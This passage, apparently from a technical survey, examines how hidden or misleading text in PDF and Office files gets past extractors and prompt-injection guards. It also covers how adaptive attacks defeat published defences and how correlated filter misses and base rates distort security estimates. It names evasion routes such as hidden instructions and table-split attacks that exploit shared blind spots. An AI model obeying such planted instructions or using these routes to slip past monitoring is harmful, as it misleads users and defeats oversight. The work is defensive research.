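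Results for other services also varied by access route. Anthropic's Sonnet 4.6 exposed 15 gaps through the API and 19 in web chat. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 exposed 21 through the company's own API but 17 through Microsoft's Azure cloud. By contrast, three Anthropic models of different capability exposed the same 15 gaps through the API, so exposure seems to depend more on the software that handles the file than on the model. Ollama and LM Studio, two popular programs for running models on one's own computer, also put misleading text in the model's context for 16 and 17 of the gaps, respectively.

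These tests date from the spring of 2026, and vendors may have changed how they handle files since then.

### Tests with Office files

In October 2026, Li tested five Office documents, each designed to mislead through a different mechanism. He gave each document ten times to each of four chat assistants and four coding agents, which are programs that write and run code for a user. In 64% of the 400 trials, the system adopted the false reading without mentioning any discrepancy, which counted as a success for the attacker.

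This percentage is less precise than one from 400 independent trials would be. Most systems failed on a given document either every time or never, so the trials are closer to 40 observations (five documents on eight systems). The result shows that the problem is widespread, but five purpose-built documents can't establish a failure rate for real files.

The spreadsheet total misled seven of the eight systems in at least nine of ten trials. Hidden injection succeeded in 65% of trials and silent omission in 58%. The omission figure is harder to interpret for the chat assistants, because Li asked them only to summarise the file, and a summary can leave out a pressure limit for brevity even if the model read it.

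Li removed this doubt with a controlled experiment. He gave three recent models text either from markitdown, a common Microsoft extractor, or from a clean version of the same document, then asked direct questions, such as what the pump's maximum pressure was. In every trial, the models answered correctly when given the clean text and followed markitdown's text when given that instead. When asked about the pump using markitdown's text, they replied that the document didn't state a limit, which was correct for the text they had.

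Better reasoning wouldn't necessarily have helped. One model, Claude Opus 5.5, checked the inflated budget total against the individual items, and they added up because the extractor had ignored the number format on all of them.

Claude Code and Google's Antigravity gave the attacker's reading in only 24% and 22% of trials, because they often unpacked the document and inspected its parts. Codex and Copilot CLI, which relied on standard extraction, gave it in more than 80%. Gemini's web chat, which had resisted every short PDF in Liu and Ming's tests, failed in all 50 trials with Office files, so a good result for one file type is a poor guide to results for another.

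### Guards that receive only extracted text

A guard placed after the extractor receives the words that the extractor passes on, which avoids one mismatch, but it can no longer tell whether those words were visible. *CrackedPDFs* (Thienpreecha and Subramanian, 2026) studied the effect of this loss with 29,322 generated one-page PDFs, a third of which contained a hidden instruction. The test set includes a harmless variant of the same base document for each hostile file, so a detector has to find signs of the instruction itself and cannot rely on recognising how the files were made.

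They tested PromptGuard, Meta's classifier for detecting prompt injections, on the extracted text, and it caught only about a quarter of the 973 hostile files. These misses were classifier errors by the definition above, since the instruction was in the text the classifier received. Extraction may still have contributed by removing the evidence that the instruction had been hidden. A sentence that looks like a company policy can seem harmless in plain text, and the strongest reason to distrust it may be that someone hid it. Losing that evidence may also affect the model, as Khodayari and colleagues' plain-text results suggest.

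Thienpreecha and Subramanian's own detector combined the extracted text with features of the file, such as text positions and drawing settings. It caught 971 of the 973 hostile files and raised 78 false alarms on 1,946 harmless ones. Nearly all the false alarms were on the matched variants, which are harmless files that closely resemble an attack. The detector flagged about 8% of these, roughly double its overall false-alarm rate of 4%.

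The comparison with PromptGuard overstates the value of file structure. The researchers trained their detector on files from the same generator that produced the test set, while PromptGuard had no such training. The two detectors that used only structural features did much worse, and the weaker one scored about as well as a program that flags every file. A detector trained on text alone scored perfectly, but it had learned to spot markers that the generator put around each instruction. The researchers removed these markers for their combined detector but didn't report results for a text-only detector trained on the cleaned text, so it isn't clear how much the structural features contributed.

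The combined detector also performed poorly on some kinds of attack that weren't in its training data. For one of them, it scored the hostile file above its harmless variant in only 42% of pairs, which is worse than guessing. Thienpreecha and Subramanian don't claim that it would work on real documents or against attackers who adapt to it.

A guard may receive the right text but not inspect it in the form the model processes. *Prompt Overflow* (Zhou, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) points out that many guards score a long input in short, separate windows, while the model reads it whole.

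### Comparing the remedies

An operator can read the page as a person would, search the file for features that cause mismatches, or give the check and the model the same text, called a canonical form. Li's defence, Prism, builds a canonical form for Office files.

| Remedy | Reported cost | What it covers | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drawing each page and recognising the characters | Over 20 seconds per PDF (Liu and Ming) | Differences between the visible page and the extracted text | Hostile text in plain view; recognition errors |
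| Scanning the file's structure | Under 0.3 seconds per PDF (Liu and Ming) | Known causes of mismatch | New causes; whether a difference changes the meaning |
| One canonical form for check and model | 0.5 milliseconds per Office file, or about 12 seconds if Prism must draw pages (Li) | Differences between what the check and the model read | Errors in the canonical form; text that reaches the model by another route |

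Processing 100,000 PDFs as page images, at 20 seconds each, would take one machine 23 days, while scanning them would take about eight hours, so services are tempted to avoid page images. But page images protect the model only if the service uses them for every document, as the 120-page result shows. PDF viewers can also display the same file differently, so the image may not match what a particular employee saw.

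Markwood and colleagues proposed a form of character recognition that takes less computation. Their program checks each distinct character in a document's fonts once, so it examines 100 to 2,000 shapes for a paper of 50,000 to 75,000 characters. The check can detect a font whose shapes don't match its text, but not a disabled layer or a changed reading order.

Liu and Ming's scanner detected all 25 of their gaps, but they had written each rule for the gap it was tested on, so the result is little evidence of how well it would detect other people's attacks. The scanner also flags harmless files. In a collection of academic papers, about 7% triggered its font rules, mostly because the typesetting system TeX often leaves out font-to-Unicode tables. The researchers inspected 30 of these papers and found nothing hostile. They recommend using the scanner to choose which files need a closer look.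 Scanning every paper and rendering only the flagged ones would take roughly two seconds per paper on average, but it would miss any gap the scanner doesn't recognise.

Scanning Office files does little to catch text that the extractor silently drops. More than half of Word documents have a footer, so a scanner that flagged footers would flag most of the collection. To find out whether the extractor kept a footer's text, the operator has to compare the visible page with the extractor's output.

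The simplest way to give the guard and the model the same form is to run the guard on the exact text the model will receive. This adds almost no overhead, but it doesn't help the employee who saw a different page. The guard also gets no sign of which text was hidden. A better canonical form includes only what a person can see, or labels the text that a person can't see.

Li designed Prism to follow the Office standard's rules on visibility and number formats, so it drops hidden text, keeps footers and returns $1,000 for the budget total. When the position of text affects its meaning, Prism draws the page with two different programs and compares the readings. If they disagree, it reports the passage as ambiguous. About 21% of the Word documents in Li's collection contained text boxes or drawings that might need this slower step, which would bring the average processing time to about 2.5 seconds.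 Almost all presentations would need it.

Prism recovered the visible content of all 28 additional documents that Li created to test it. Three models answered every question correctly when given its output and every question wrongly when given the ordinary extraction. But Li wrote both the attacks and the defence, and the 28 documents used only mechanisms that Prism was built to handle. When he used Prism to check other extractors' output, it flagged 5 of 193 harmless files. The fast part of Prism doesn't yet cover chart text or printed headers in spreadsheets, and text too small for a person to read can still get past it.

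A canonical form also has to cover everything the model receives, including metadata such as titles. If a later stage shortens or reorders the text, the guard has approved a version the model never reads. The same problem arises with web pages, because extractors used in curation and HTML cleaning in retrieval systems also determine which parts of a page to keep.

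## What a test of one stage shows and where it misleads

Thienpreecha and Subramanian tested their PDF detector by isolating one stage, feeding it prepared inputs and counting its errors, which is the most common approach. Engineers have several methods for testing a stage on its own, and each supports a different claim.

A labelled benchmark is a set of inputs already marked as hostile or clean. The tester runs the stage on all of them and reports its recall (the share of hostile inputs it flags) and its false-positive rate (the share of clean inputs it flags). Both are estimates for inputs drawn in the same way as the benchmark. The guard that stopped 490 of 500 hostile documents has a measured miss rate of 2%. With sampling error alone, the true rate for that kind of document could be anywhere from about 1.1% to 3.6%.

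In red teaming, people or programs try to get something harmful past the stage and revise their attempts as they learn. One success proves that the stage can fail, but a run without one shows only that these attackers failed with the time, skill and access they had. *RAISED* (2026), which presents a training method to help AI agents resist injections, describes an automated attack search that in most set-ups never had a partial success to learn from, so the paper doesn't count the search's failure as evidence of resistance to adaptive attackers.

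Fuzzing tests a parser, such as the PDF extractor, by running it on huge numbers of generated files that are malformed or slightly altered and watching for crashes and hangs. A long run without a crash is evidence that the parser can handle files of those kinds. It doesn't show that the extracted text is right, so an extractor that silently drops every footer could pass. To find that fault, the tester needs a known correct answer or a second program to compare with. Liu and Ming compared programs by running the same PDFs through several tools.

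A unit test gives a rule one input and checks for the expected output, for instance that the mail gateway removes a banned file type. If a rule has only a few possible cases, an engineer can test them all, but rules about language have too many cases for that. *PIDS-Bench* (Shire and Kim, 2026), a benchmark for prompt injection detectors, includes a set of keyword rules as a baseline. In the main test, the rules raised no false alarms but caught only 3.5% of the injections, even though every one of them could pass its own unit test.

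A formal guarantee is a proof that a program has some property for every input in a defined set. It can cover untested inputs, but someone has to define the property and the set. *Adversarial ML Problems Are Getting Harder to Solve and to Evaluate* (Rando, Zhang et al.) argues that defining them is rarely possible for language models. For image classifiers, researchers could prove that no pixel change below a certain size would alter the result. Attacks on language models have no comparable size limit, and "harmful output" has no agreed formal definition.

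Proofs are still possible for narrow rules around the model, such as one that stops an assistant from emailing anyone outside the company. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (2026) proposes testing such rules against an attacker who knows the policy and may fake provenance labels or persuade the user to approve an action. The proof would hold in both cases, but the harmful action could go ahead.

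### From tested stages to a secure pipeline

An operator with a good test report for every stage may conclude that the pipeline is secure. That conclusion depends on seven premises:

- The list of stages is complete.
- Each test used inputs like those that reach the stage in operation.
- Each test measured protection against the harm in question.
- Attackers won't change their inputs in response to the defences.
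- Each stage runs with the settings it had in the test.
- The results for separate stages can be combined.
- The remaining errors, including false alarms, are few enough to tolerate.

The unmapped OCR service in the email example shows that a list of stages can be incomplete. Combining the test results of two filters is unsafe when both tend to miss the same documents, because the second filter then adds less protection than its own test suggests. The other premises fail often enough that researchers have measured the effects, mostly on guards.

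### Attacks unlike those in the test

*When Benchmarks Lie* (Fomin, 2026) measured how much a detector's score depends on having seen similar examples in training. Fomin, who works for the security vendor Zenity, collected 105,000 prompts from 18 datasets and trained classifiers on a language model's internal activity as it read them. The score was AUROC, the probability that a classifier rates a random attack above a random clean prompt.

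The AUROC was 0.996 when the training and test prompts came from the same datasets. It fell to 0.912 when Fomin held out one whole dataset at a time for testing. Across four language models, the drop ranged from 8.0 to 16.5 points. Results for single datasets varied more. On one held-out dataset of attacks on AI agents, the classifier for one model caught 98.9% of the attacks, while the classifier for another caught none.

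The classifiers may have learned to recognise the datasets. Six contained only attacks and five only clean prompts, so knowing where a prompt came from was often enough to label it correctly. A separate classifier identified the source 96.6% of the time. Fomin doesn't claim that this caused the drop, because removing the features that looked like shortcuts barely changed the score.

Guards that anyone can download have similar trouble. *Confidently Wrong* (Biswas, 2026) tested two from Meta and one from ProtectAI. Biswas set each guard's threshold, the score at which it flags an input, so that it flagged 1% of the clean prompts in a standard benchmark. At these thresholds, the guards missed between 1% and 14% of jailbreaks, which are prompts meant to get around a model's safety training. They missed 69%, 69% and 97% of the instructions that Biswas had placed in emails and tables to redirect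 the model's task.

The surrounding document caused part of the problem. ProtectAI's guard gave one group of instructions an average score of 0.52 when they appeared alone but only 0.07 inside documents, so a benchmark of bare instructions is a poor guide to how that guard would perform on the document path. The guards also missed 53% to 84% of attacks in the benchmark that Biswas had used to set the thresholds, so unfamiliar attacks don't explain all the misses.

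A guard may also face a type of attack it was not designed to detect. *Context-Aware Prompt Injection Detection via Small Language Models in RAG Pipelines* (Rai, 2026) describes a guard that caught 99.4% of attacks in test data from the same generator as its training data. Its recall was close to zero on an outside collection of documents with fabricated facts. Rai explains that the guard detects instructions that conflict with the user's request, and a fluent false statement contains no such instructions.

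### Filters credited with another job

Suppose a curation filter drops badly written pages, and a test shows that it removes most of the hostile pages collected last year. The operator may then count it as a security control. But if those pages were mostly clumsy spam, the filter removed them for their poor writing and would keep a well-written hostile page. Filters that judge code quality can pass defective programs for the same reason.

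Operators can also mistake a safety filter for a defense against prompt injection. In Fomin's comparison, Llama Guard, a Meta classifier for harmful conversations, caught 97.4% of harmful requests but only 27.4% of indirect prompt injections. An operator who saw only the higher figure could easily overestimate how well this stage protects against hostile documents.

### Fixed attacks and adaptive attackers

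In a fixed-set test, the attacks stay the same however the stage responds. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) tested 12 published defences against attackers who adapt. The attacks came from programs that proposed an input, scored the result and used the score to improve the next attempt, and from a competition with more than 500 human participants. The original evaluations reported attack success rates near zero for most of the 12 defences, but the adaptive attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of them.

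Four of the 12 defences were guards. The automated search succeeded more than 90% of the time against three of them and 71% of the time against the fourth, PIGuard. In these tests, the attacking program could see the guard's confidence score, which someone who emails in a contract normally couldn't. The human participants often had limited feedback, but together they succeeded in every one of a selected set of scenarios, while the automated search succeeded in 69% of them.

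He, Wang and colleagues (2026) also compared fixed and adaptive attacks in a later study, *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment*, which tested seven of the same 12 defences on two small models.

| Test | Success of fixed attacks | Success of adaptive attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Two defences that add emphasis to the user's task (Nasr and colleagues) | As low as 1% | Over 95% |
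| MetaSecAlign, a model trained to resist injections (Nasr and colleagues) | 2% | 96% |
| Seven defences on one small model, average of the best attack on each (He and colleagues) | 21.7% | 41.8% |

Adaptive attacks did better in every row, but the margin varied with the attacker's budget, the model and the choice of cases. Nasr and colleagues deliberately gave their attackers large computing resources. He and colleagues ran the fixed attacks on 420 cases but the adaptive ones on only 40 that they had selected as vulnerable, which may explain part of the increase. None of these figures estimates the share of hostile uploads that would get through a company's guard, since that also depends on who attacks and how hard they try.

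The result of an adaptive test also depends on the attacker. *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* (2026) compared two automated attackers on 80 scenarios that Nasr and colleagues had also used. A ready-made attacker succeeded in 2 scenarios, and the researchers' own succeeded in 6 when allowed 25 queries. That difference is small enough to be partly chance, but in a wider comparison, defences failed more often when a stronger model ran the attack. A defence that passes this year may therefore fail the same test when attackers have better models.

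Researchers report better results for some newer defences. None of six adaptive attacks succeeded more than 10% of the time against a model that He and colleagues trained to check each action against the user's task. *WARD* (2026) trained a guard in rounds against an attacker that adapted to it, and reports near-perfect recall on four outside benchmarks. *AlignSentinel* (2026) reports that its detector works well on attacks outside its training data and misses only slightly more under adaptive attack. These results are encouraging, but in each case the researchers were testing their own defence. Many of the defences that Nasr and colleagues broke had also done well in their developers' tests.

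### Success at the stage and success at the model

Shire and Kim count an attack as successful if the detector lets it through. They say this doesn't show whether the model would obey the attack's instructions. A frozen-context test skips the retriever, so it can't show whether the document carrying the attack would have reached the model.

Biswas ran 210 injections through two small open models as well as the guards, to measure how often an injection that a guard misses also works on a model. ProtectAI's guard missed 68% of the injections, but only 26% both got past it and worked on the larger model. The miss rate alone would therefore greatly overstate the harm in this set-up.

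The guards showed little sign of being better at catching the more dangerous attacks. The attacks that ProtectAI's guard and the larger Meta guard missed worked about as often as those they caught. These two guards let through 53% to 68% of the attacks that worked, and the smaller Meta guard let through almost all of them. The target models had no other protection, so the rates could be quite different for a stronger model.

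*BrowseSafe++* (2026) checks whether a model flags a hostile web page when asked to classify it, and whether the same model follows the page's instruction when given a task. Recording both outcomes for each input makes it possible to distinguish a missed attack that does no harm from one that works.

Researchers often use a language model to judge whether an attack succeeded, and this judge can also distort the result. Rando and colleagues point out that if the defence uses the same model to block harmful output, the judge will rate that defence as perfect even when the model misses harmful answers.

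### Settings that differ between test and operation

*Reflex-Guard* (2026) tested a guard on three families of attack that differed from its training data. At the default threshold of 0.25, the guard caught every example from two families and none of the 60 from the third. At a threshold of 0.03, it caught every example from all three. A report that gave only the second result would badly mislead an operator who kept the default. Lowering the threshold may also flag more clean text, so an operator can't choose a threshold by recall alone.

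When a guard is a prompted language model, the wording of its prompt is also a setting. Fomin tried four prompts with one model. Recall on indirect injections ranged from 11% to 93%, and the false-positive rate from 1.4% to 18.9%. The old figures no longer apply if, after the test, a developer rewords the prompt or a supplier changes the hosted model without notice.

### Why most alarms can be false

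A guard with a low false-positive rate can still produce mostly false alarms if hostile items are rare. Suppose that *k* clean items arrive for each hostile one. The guard flags the hostile item with probability *r*, its recall, and each clean item with probability *f*, its false-positive rate. For each hostile item, it therefore raises an average of *r* true alarms and *kf* false ones. The share of alarms that are false is:

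*kf* / (*kf* + *r*)

The table applies this to a guard that catches 98% of hostile items (*r* = 0.98) and wrongly flags 1% of clean ones (*f* = 0.01).

| Clean items per hostile item (*k*) | Share of alarms that are false | False alarms per true alarm |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0% | 0.01 |
| 9 | 8.4% | 0.09 |
| 10,000 | 99.0% | 102 |

Benchmarks tend to be near the top of the table. In Shire and Kim's main test set, 53% of the prompts are injections. On the open web, Khodayari and colleagues' counts suggest that roughly one page in 100,000 contains an injection. At that ratio, the same guard would raise about 1,000 false alarms for each true one. The ratio in a company's uploads may be very different, and few companies know it.

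Raising recall does little to reduce the share of alarms that are false. With *k* at 10,000, raising recall *r* from 0.98 to 1 still leaves 99% of alarms false. For half the alarms to be true, the false-positive rate *f* must fall to *r*/*k*, or about one false alarm per 10,000 clean items. *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (Axelsson, 1999) made this argument about detecting network break-ins and concluded that the false-alarm rate limits a detector's performance. *PromptShield* (2025) applies the argument to prompt injection and prioritizes a low false-positive rate.

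Researchers increasingly report results in a form that accounts for false alarms. *Passing the Test You Trained On* (2026) compares detectors by their recall at a 1% false-positive rate. It sets the threshold on the same clean data used in the test, which favours the detectors, as the paper acknowledges. Even if the true false-positive rate were 1%, there would be about 100 false alarms per attack at *k* = 10,000 clean items per attack.

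*What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents* (2026) reports on one detector with an AUROC of 0.879, which looks good. But when its threshold was set to catch 80% of attacks and attacks made up 2% of the traffic, it raised 12.2 false alerts for every true one.

The false-positive rate also depends on which clean text is tested. That detector flagged 11.8% of ordinary harmless cases but 38.7% of deliberately difficult ones. Shire and Kim's best detector flagged 1.2% of ordinary clean prompts and 31% of harmless prompts on security-related topics from public collections. They chose the second group as a stress test, so 31% isn't a forecast for normal traffic, but a company that handles a lot of security documentation might see a rate closer to that. If *f* is 0.31 and *r* is 0.98, 74% of alarms would be false even with only nine clean items per hostile one.

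False alarms can also weaken the protection. UT Austin's *Intrusion Detection*, a set of lecture slides, warns that people may ignore or disable a system that raises false alarms too often. An operator might instead raise the threshold until the complaints stop, which can reduce recall below the figure in the test report.

### When a single-stage test is enough

Single-stage tests usually take little time and few resources, and they make faults easier to locate. When an attack fails in an end-to-end test, it can be unclear whether the guard stopped it or the model ignored it. Shire and Kim give this uncertainty as a reason to test detectors separately. They add that measures of attack success don't count the clean inputs that a detector blocks.

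Repeating the same test can reveal a regression, meaning a fault introduced by a change. If a guard stopped 490 of 500 documents before an update and stops only 470 after it, the guard has probably got worse. The operator can hold back the update without knowing how closely those documents resemble future uploads. A fixed test set helps here because any difference in the results must come from the stage or from random variation in its output.

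A single-stage test can also disprove a claim. If a security case depends on the guard reading whole contracts, one test showing that it stops after 3,000 tokens disproves that assumption. Unit tests can justify a claim about a simple gateway rule if they cover every case the rule distinguishes.

Some positive security claims also depend mainly on one stage, especially a final stage that all output must pass through. *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026) tested nine defence set-ups against more than 20,000 attacks from a program that adapted over hundreds of rounds. Every defence that relied on the model to protect itself eventually failed. A check in ordinary application code examined each answer before the user received it, and nothing leaked in 15,000 attacks. This is good evidence that such a check can keep secrets out of answers, but it doesn't cover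 other harm, such as an agent deleting a file, or any route that avoids the check.

A benchmark can support an estimate of how much harmful material a filter will miss when nobody is trying to hide that material, as with old price lists or copied abuse. The operator needs to take a random sample of recent content at the point where it enters the filter, label it by hand and run the filter on it with the filter's normal settings. The operator needs a new sample after any change to an earlier stage or to those settings.

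## Calculating what survives a chain of stages

An operator who tests the extractor, the guard and the retriever separately gets three pass rates and may want one figure for the whole path. Multiplying the three rates will usually give the wrong figure, because each test used its own inputs. Multiplying can give the right figure if each rate is measured on the inputs that reach that stage in the full pipeline.

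Let *c*₁ be the share of hostile inputs that pass the first stage, *c*₂ the share of those that also pass the second, and so on. These are conditional pass rates. The survival rate *S*, the share of hostile inputs that reach the model with their harmful effect intact, is:

*S* = *c*₁ × *c*₂ × … × *c*ₙ

This formula holds whatever the stages do. If 1,000 hostile documents enter, the first stage passes 100 and the second passes 40 of those, then *S* is 10% × 40%, or 4%. An isolated rate is the share of a prepared set that a stage passes when it receives the set directly. Given the original 1,000 directly, the second stage might have passed only 10%. Its rate on the 100 is higher, at 40%, because the first stage has already removed the clumsy attacks, which the second would also have stopped.

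The tester has to define a pass before counting. Some guards send doubtful items to a human reviewer. Yang (2026), in *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer*, tested one that missed 1.4% of dangerous items if referrals counted as stopped and 9.8% if they did not. The lower figure is right only if a reviewer exists and rejects the dangerous items the guard refers.

### When two filters miss the same inputs

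Two filters that each miss 10% of attacks let through 1% if their misses are independent, meaning that a miss by one doesn't change the probability that the other will miss. They let through 10% if they miss the same attacks, and nothing if they never miss the same one. In general, the share of attacks that all *n* filters miss is at most the smallest of their miss rates when tested alone, and at least the sum of those rates minus (*n* − 1), or zero if that is negative.

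Testing two filters separately therefore guarantees only that the pair does no worse than the better filter. Even this guarantee no longer holds if a stage between them changes the text, because the filters then check different content.

The exact figure depends on the correlation between the misses, *ρ*, which is 0 for independent misses and positive when the filters tend to fail together. Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026), in *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, give the formula:

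joint miss rate = *ab* + *ρ* √(*a*(1 − *a*) *b*(1 − *b*))

If two filters each have a 10% miss rate, the probability that both miss the same item is 1% + 9% × *ρ*, where *ρ* is the correlation between their misses. A correlation of 0.5 therefore raises the joint miss rate from 1% to 5.5%. The second filter still catches nearly half of what the first lets through, but multiplying the two miss rates would predict a tenfold reduction.

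Yang measured the overlap for checks on AI agents' actions, such as deleting a database. The checks included language models acting as judges and a set of 174 fixed rules that match patterns in the action's text. Yang ran all of them on the same 560 actions, each of which should have been blocked.

| Pair of checks (Yang) | Missed by each alone | Both miss, if independent | Both miss, measured |
|---|---|---|---|
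| Two language-model judges | 10.5% and 10.5% | 1.1% | 5.2% |
| Fixed rules and one judge | 13.4% and 10.5% | 1.4% | 1.3% |

Each judge missed 59 actions, including 29 that both missed. The second judge therefore missed 49% of the actions the first had missed, nearly five times its miss rate when used alone. Choosing judges from different companies made little difference. The rules' misses overlapped with the judges' about as much as chance would predict, perhaps because pattern matching and a model's reading fail for different reasons. Yang doesn't claim to have shown independence, since the counts are small. On another team's collection of risky shell scripts, the rules' and judges' misses overlapped considerably more.

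A filter's score when tested alone is also a poor guide to what it adds to the chain. Extra rules for cloud systems cut the rule set's own miss rate by a fifth, but they caught nothing that a panel of three judges had missed. A buyer comparing two filters should therefore test both on the attacks that get past the existing stages.

### Knight and Leveson's experiment

Engineers relied on failures being independent long before they built guards for language models. In N-version programming, several people or teams write the same program from one specification, and a voter takes the majority output. If failures were independent, two versions that each fail once in 1,000 runs would fail together once in a million. Knight and Leveson reported the classic test of this assumption in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986).

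Students at universities in Virginia and California wrote 27 versions of a program that reads radar data and decides whether to launch an interceptor missile. They were told not to discuss the work with each other. Each version had to pass 200 randomly generated test cases to enter the experiment. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 on the same million cases and compared the outputs with those of an extensively tested reference program.

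The versions were very reliable. Six never failed, and the worst failed in just under 1% of cases. If they had failed independently at their individual rates, more than one version would have failed in about 126 cases. This happened in 1,255 cases, about ten times as many, and in two of them eight versions failed at once. Similar teaching at one university can't explain the result, because the shared faults involved versions from both universities.

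Four programmers made the same mistake of comparing the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which gives wrong answers in borderline cases when the computer rounds its numbers. Knight and Leveson suggest that some parts of a problem may be harder for everyone. Filters can share weaknesses in the same way, for example if few developers have training examples in a particular language.

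Algirdas Avizienis, a leading proponent of N-version programming, and several of his former students objected that Knight and Leveson's experiment had imposed no development method, that 200 acceptance cases were too few, and that the program was too small and had been written by a student class. Avizienis (1990), in *Software Fault Tolerance*, describes a stricter process, with rules for isolating the teams and controlling how they communicate. He and his colleagues expected such a process to remove most of the faults, and they pointed out that their own experiment at UCLA had produced very few identical ones.

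*A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* answered that the students had tested their programs before the 200 cases, which only checked that a version was fit to enter the experiment. The versions failed in 0.07% of runs on average, far less often than those in the only earlier UCLA experiment with a published failure rate. UCLA had also used students, and its program of about 1,300 lines was small by industrial standards too.

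Knight and Leveson's most important point was that counting identical faults doesn't test independence, because a vote goes wrong when versions fail on the same input, and different faults can cause that. The UCLA researchers had not published the failure rates needed to test it. A later NASA experiment, reported in *An experimental evaluation of software redundancy as a strategy for improving reliability*, tested independence on 20 programs built with a method close to UCLA's. According to Knight and Leveson, it reached the same conclusion as theirs.

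The reply deals well with the complaints about quality and testing, though neither side had data on large programs or professional teams. Knight and Leveson limited their conclusion to the program they had tested and did not say that extra versions are useless. Their experiment is a good reason to measure the overlap between a pipeline's filters, even when different companies built them.

### An average can hide the attack that works

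Two filters can fail together even if neither affects the other, because some types of attack are hard for both. The numbers in this table are invented. Within each type of attack, the two filters' misses are independent.

| Attack type (invented numbers) | Share of test set | Filter A misses | Filter B misses | Both miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain instruction | 90% | 1% | 1% | 0.01% |
| Instruction split across table cells | 10% | 91% | 91% | 83% |
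| Average | | 10% | 10% | 8.3% |

Each of the two filters misses 10% of attacks on average, so multiplying the averages gives a joint miss rate of 1%. The true joint rate for this test set is 8.3%, nearly all of it from attacks in table cells. An attacker who knows this will send only table attacks, and 83% of them will get through. A test set with fewer table attacks would give a lower average miss rate without making the pipeline safer.

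A real filter's miss rate can vary this much between attack types. Alotaibi and Ahmed tested a filter that looks for improbable text. It blocked every prompt that ended in a computer-generated string but none of the prompts written in fluent sentences. In Yang's study, the fixed rules missed about 6% of dangerous actions in two collections and 53% in a third, which covered cloud systems that the rules weren't written for. Pooling the three collections gives a miss rate of 13.4%, which is too high for the first two and far too low for the third.

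A report should therefore give survival separately for each attack type, with the number of trials. Readers can then also see which types were not tested, which they can't tell from an average.

### Stages that raise exposure or remove the harm

The survival formula treats each input as one item that either passes or stops. Some stages instead make an input more likely to pass later stages, or feed it to the model more often.

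Ranking affects later pass rates. In the email example, the context has room for four of the reranker's five chunks. If a tester shuffles the five, a hostile chunk has an 80% chance of fitting. If the reranker puts that chunk first because the chunk repeats the words of the question, it always fits. The conditional rate captures this effect because the tester measures it on chunks in the reranker's order.

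Copying an input can raise the chance that at least one copy survives the pipeline. Suppose a hostile page exists on 50 websites and each copy has a 1% chance of surviving. The chance that at least one survives is still 1% if the copies all survive or fail together, but about 40% if they do so independently (1 − 0.99⁵⁰). A filter that always gives identical text the same score treats exact copies alike, but may treat reworded copies differently. Deduplication can remove the extra copies, but only if it recognises them.

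A single surviving document can also enter many contexts. If the retriever picks it for 500 questions, it enters 500 contexts but counts only once in the survival rate. To estimate the expected harm, an operator should record both the share of hostile documents that survive and the number of contexts each survivor enters.

When a splitter cuts an instruction in two, the words can reach the model without the harmful effect. If the words of 40 out of 1,000 hostile documents reach the model but splitting has made 15 of them harmless, a search for the original words would give a survival rate of 4%, while the true rate is 2.5%. The search can also underestimate survival, because it misses instructions that a summariser has reworded. The tester therefore has to read what arrives, or have a checked classifier do so, as well as searching for tracers.

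Changes at one stage can alter the results of later stages in ways that isolated tests miss. Alotaibi and Ahmed tried seven safeguards on 100 harmless requests. In tests of each safeguard alone, 60 of the requests were refused at least once. When all seven were used together, 83 were refused, including 23 that the model had answered under every safeguard alone. Two of the seven change what the model reads or how its answer is produced, so the model was no longer responding to the same prompt. Hostile inputs can be affected in the same way, though the study concerns refusals of harmless requests. Reordering stages that only drop items doesn't change which items survive, but if any stage rewrites content, reordering creates a different pipeline that needs a new test.

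### How many trials a low survival rate needs

If no hostile input survives *n* independent trials, the true survival rate may still be above zero, but with 95% confidence it is below about 3/*n*. This is because the chance of seeing no survivors at a true rate of *p* is (1 − *p*)ⁿ, which falls to 5% when *p* is about 3/*n*. For example, 500 trials without a survivor bound the rate at 0.6%. To support a claim of less than one in 10,000, the operator needs about 30,000 trials without a survivor.

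One survivor raises the bound to about 4.7/*n*, or 0.95% for 500 trials. The tester should report that result even after fixing the fault, because repeating the test until nothing survives makes the bound too low.

The trials also have to be independent. If 500 documents come from ten templates with different names filled in, the pipeline may treat every document from a template alike. The test then has closer to ten trials than 500, and ten trials without a survivor only put an upper bound of 26% on the survival rate. Repeated runs of one document also add little, as in Li's tests with Office files.

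Multiplying the miss rates of individual stages takes far fewer trials than measuring the whole chain directly. Three stages that each miss 1% would together miss one in a million if their misses were independent, but checking that figure directly would take about three million trials. Aviation has faced the same difficulty at much lower rates. Regulators in practice limit critical aircraft systems to one failure in a billion hours, which by the 3/*n* rule would take three billion hours of testing without a failure to verify. Butler and Finelli conclude in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that statistical methods can't establish such rates for software. They add that experiments can't justify assuming independence at those rates either, so using several versions of the software doesn't avoid the problem.

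### Testing the whole path or estimating it by stage

A whole-path test counts survivors directly. The count includes the effects of overlapping misses, rewritten text and routes missing from the map, as long as the test inputs trigger them. But when the survival rate is low, the test leaves few survivors to study. If the true rate is 0.1%, a test with 3,000 inputs will produce about three.

A stage-by-stage estimate uses the survival formula, with each stage's rate measured on the saved output of the stage before. This shows where attacks stop. The operator can also reuse the saved output, so if only the guard changes, the new guard can run on the documents that reached the old one without repeating the extraction.

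Estimating by stage still requires many inputs, however. If three stages each pass 10% of what reaches them, the tester has to start with 30,000 hostile documents for 300 to reach the third. If the first stage stops every test document, the tester has none left for measuring the second. The tester can write new documents that resemble likely survivors, but the estimate then depends on a guess about what survivors look like. Errors in the separate rates also accumulate. With 300 documents at each of the three stages, the standard error is about 17% of the value for each rate and about 30% for their product.

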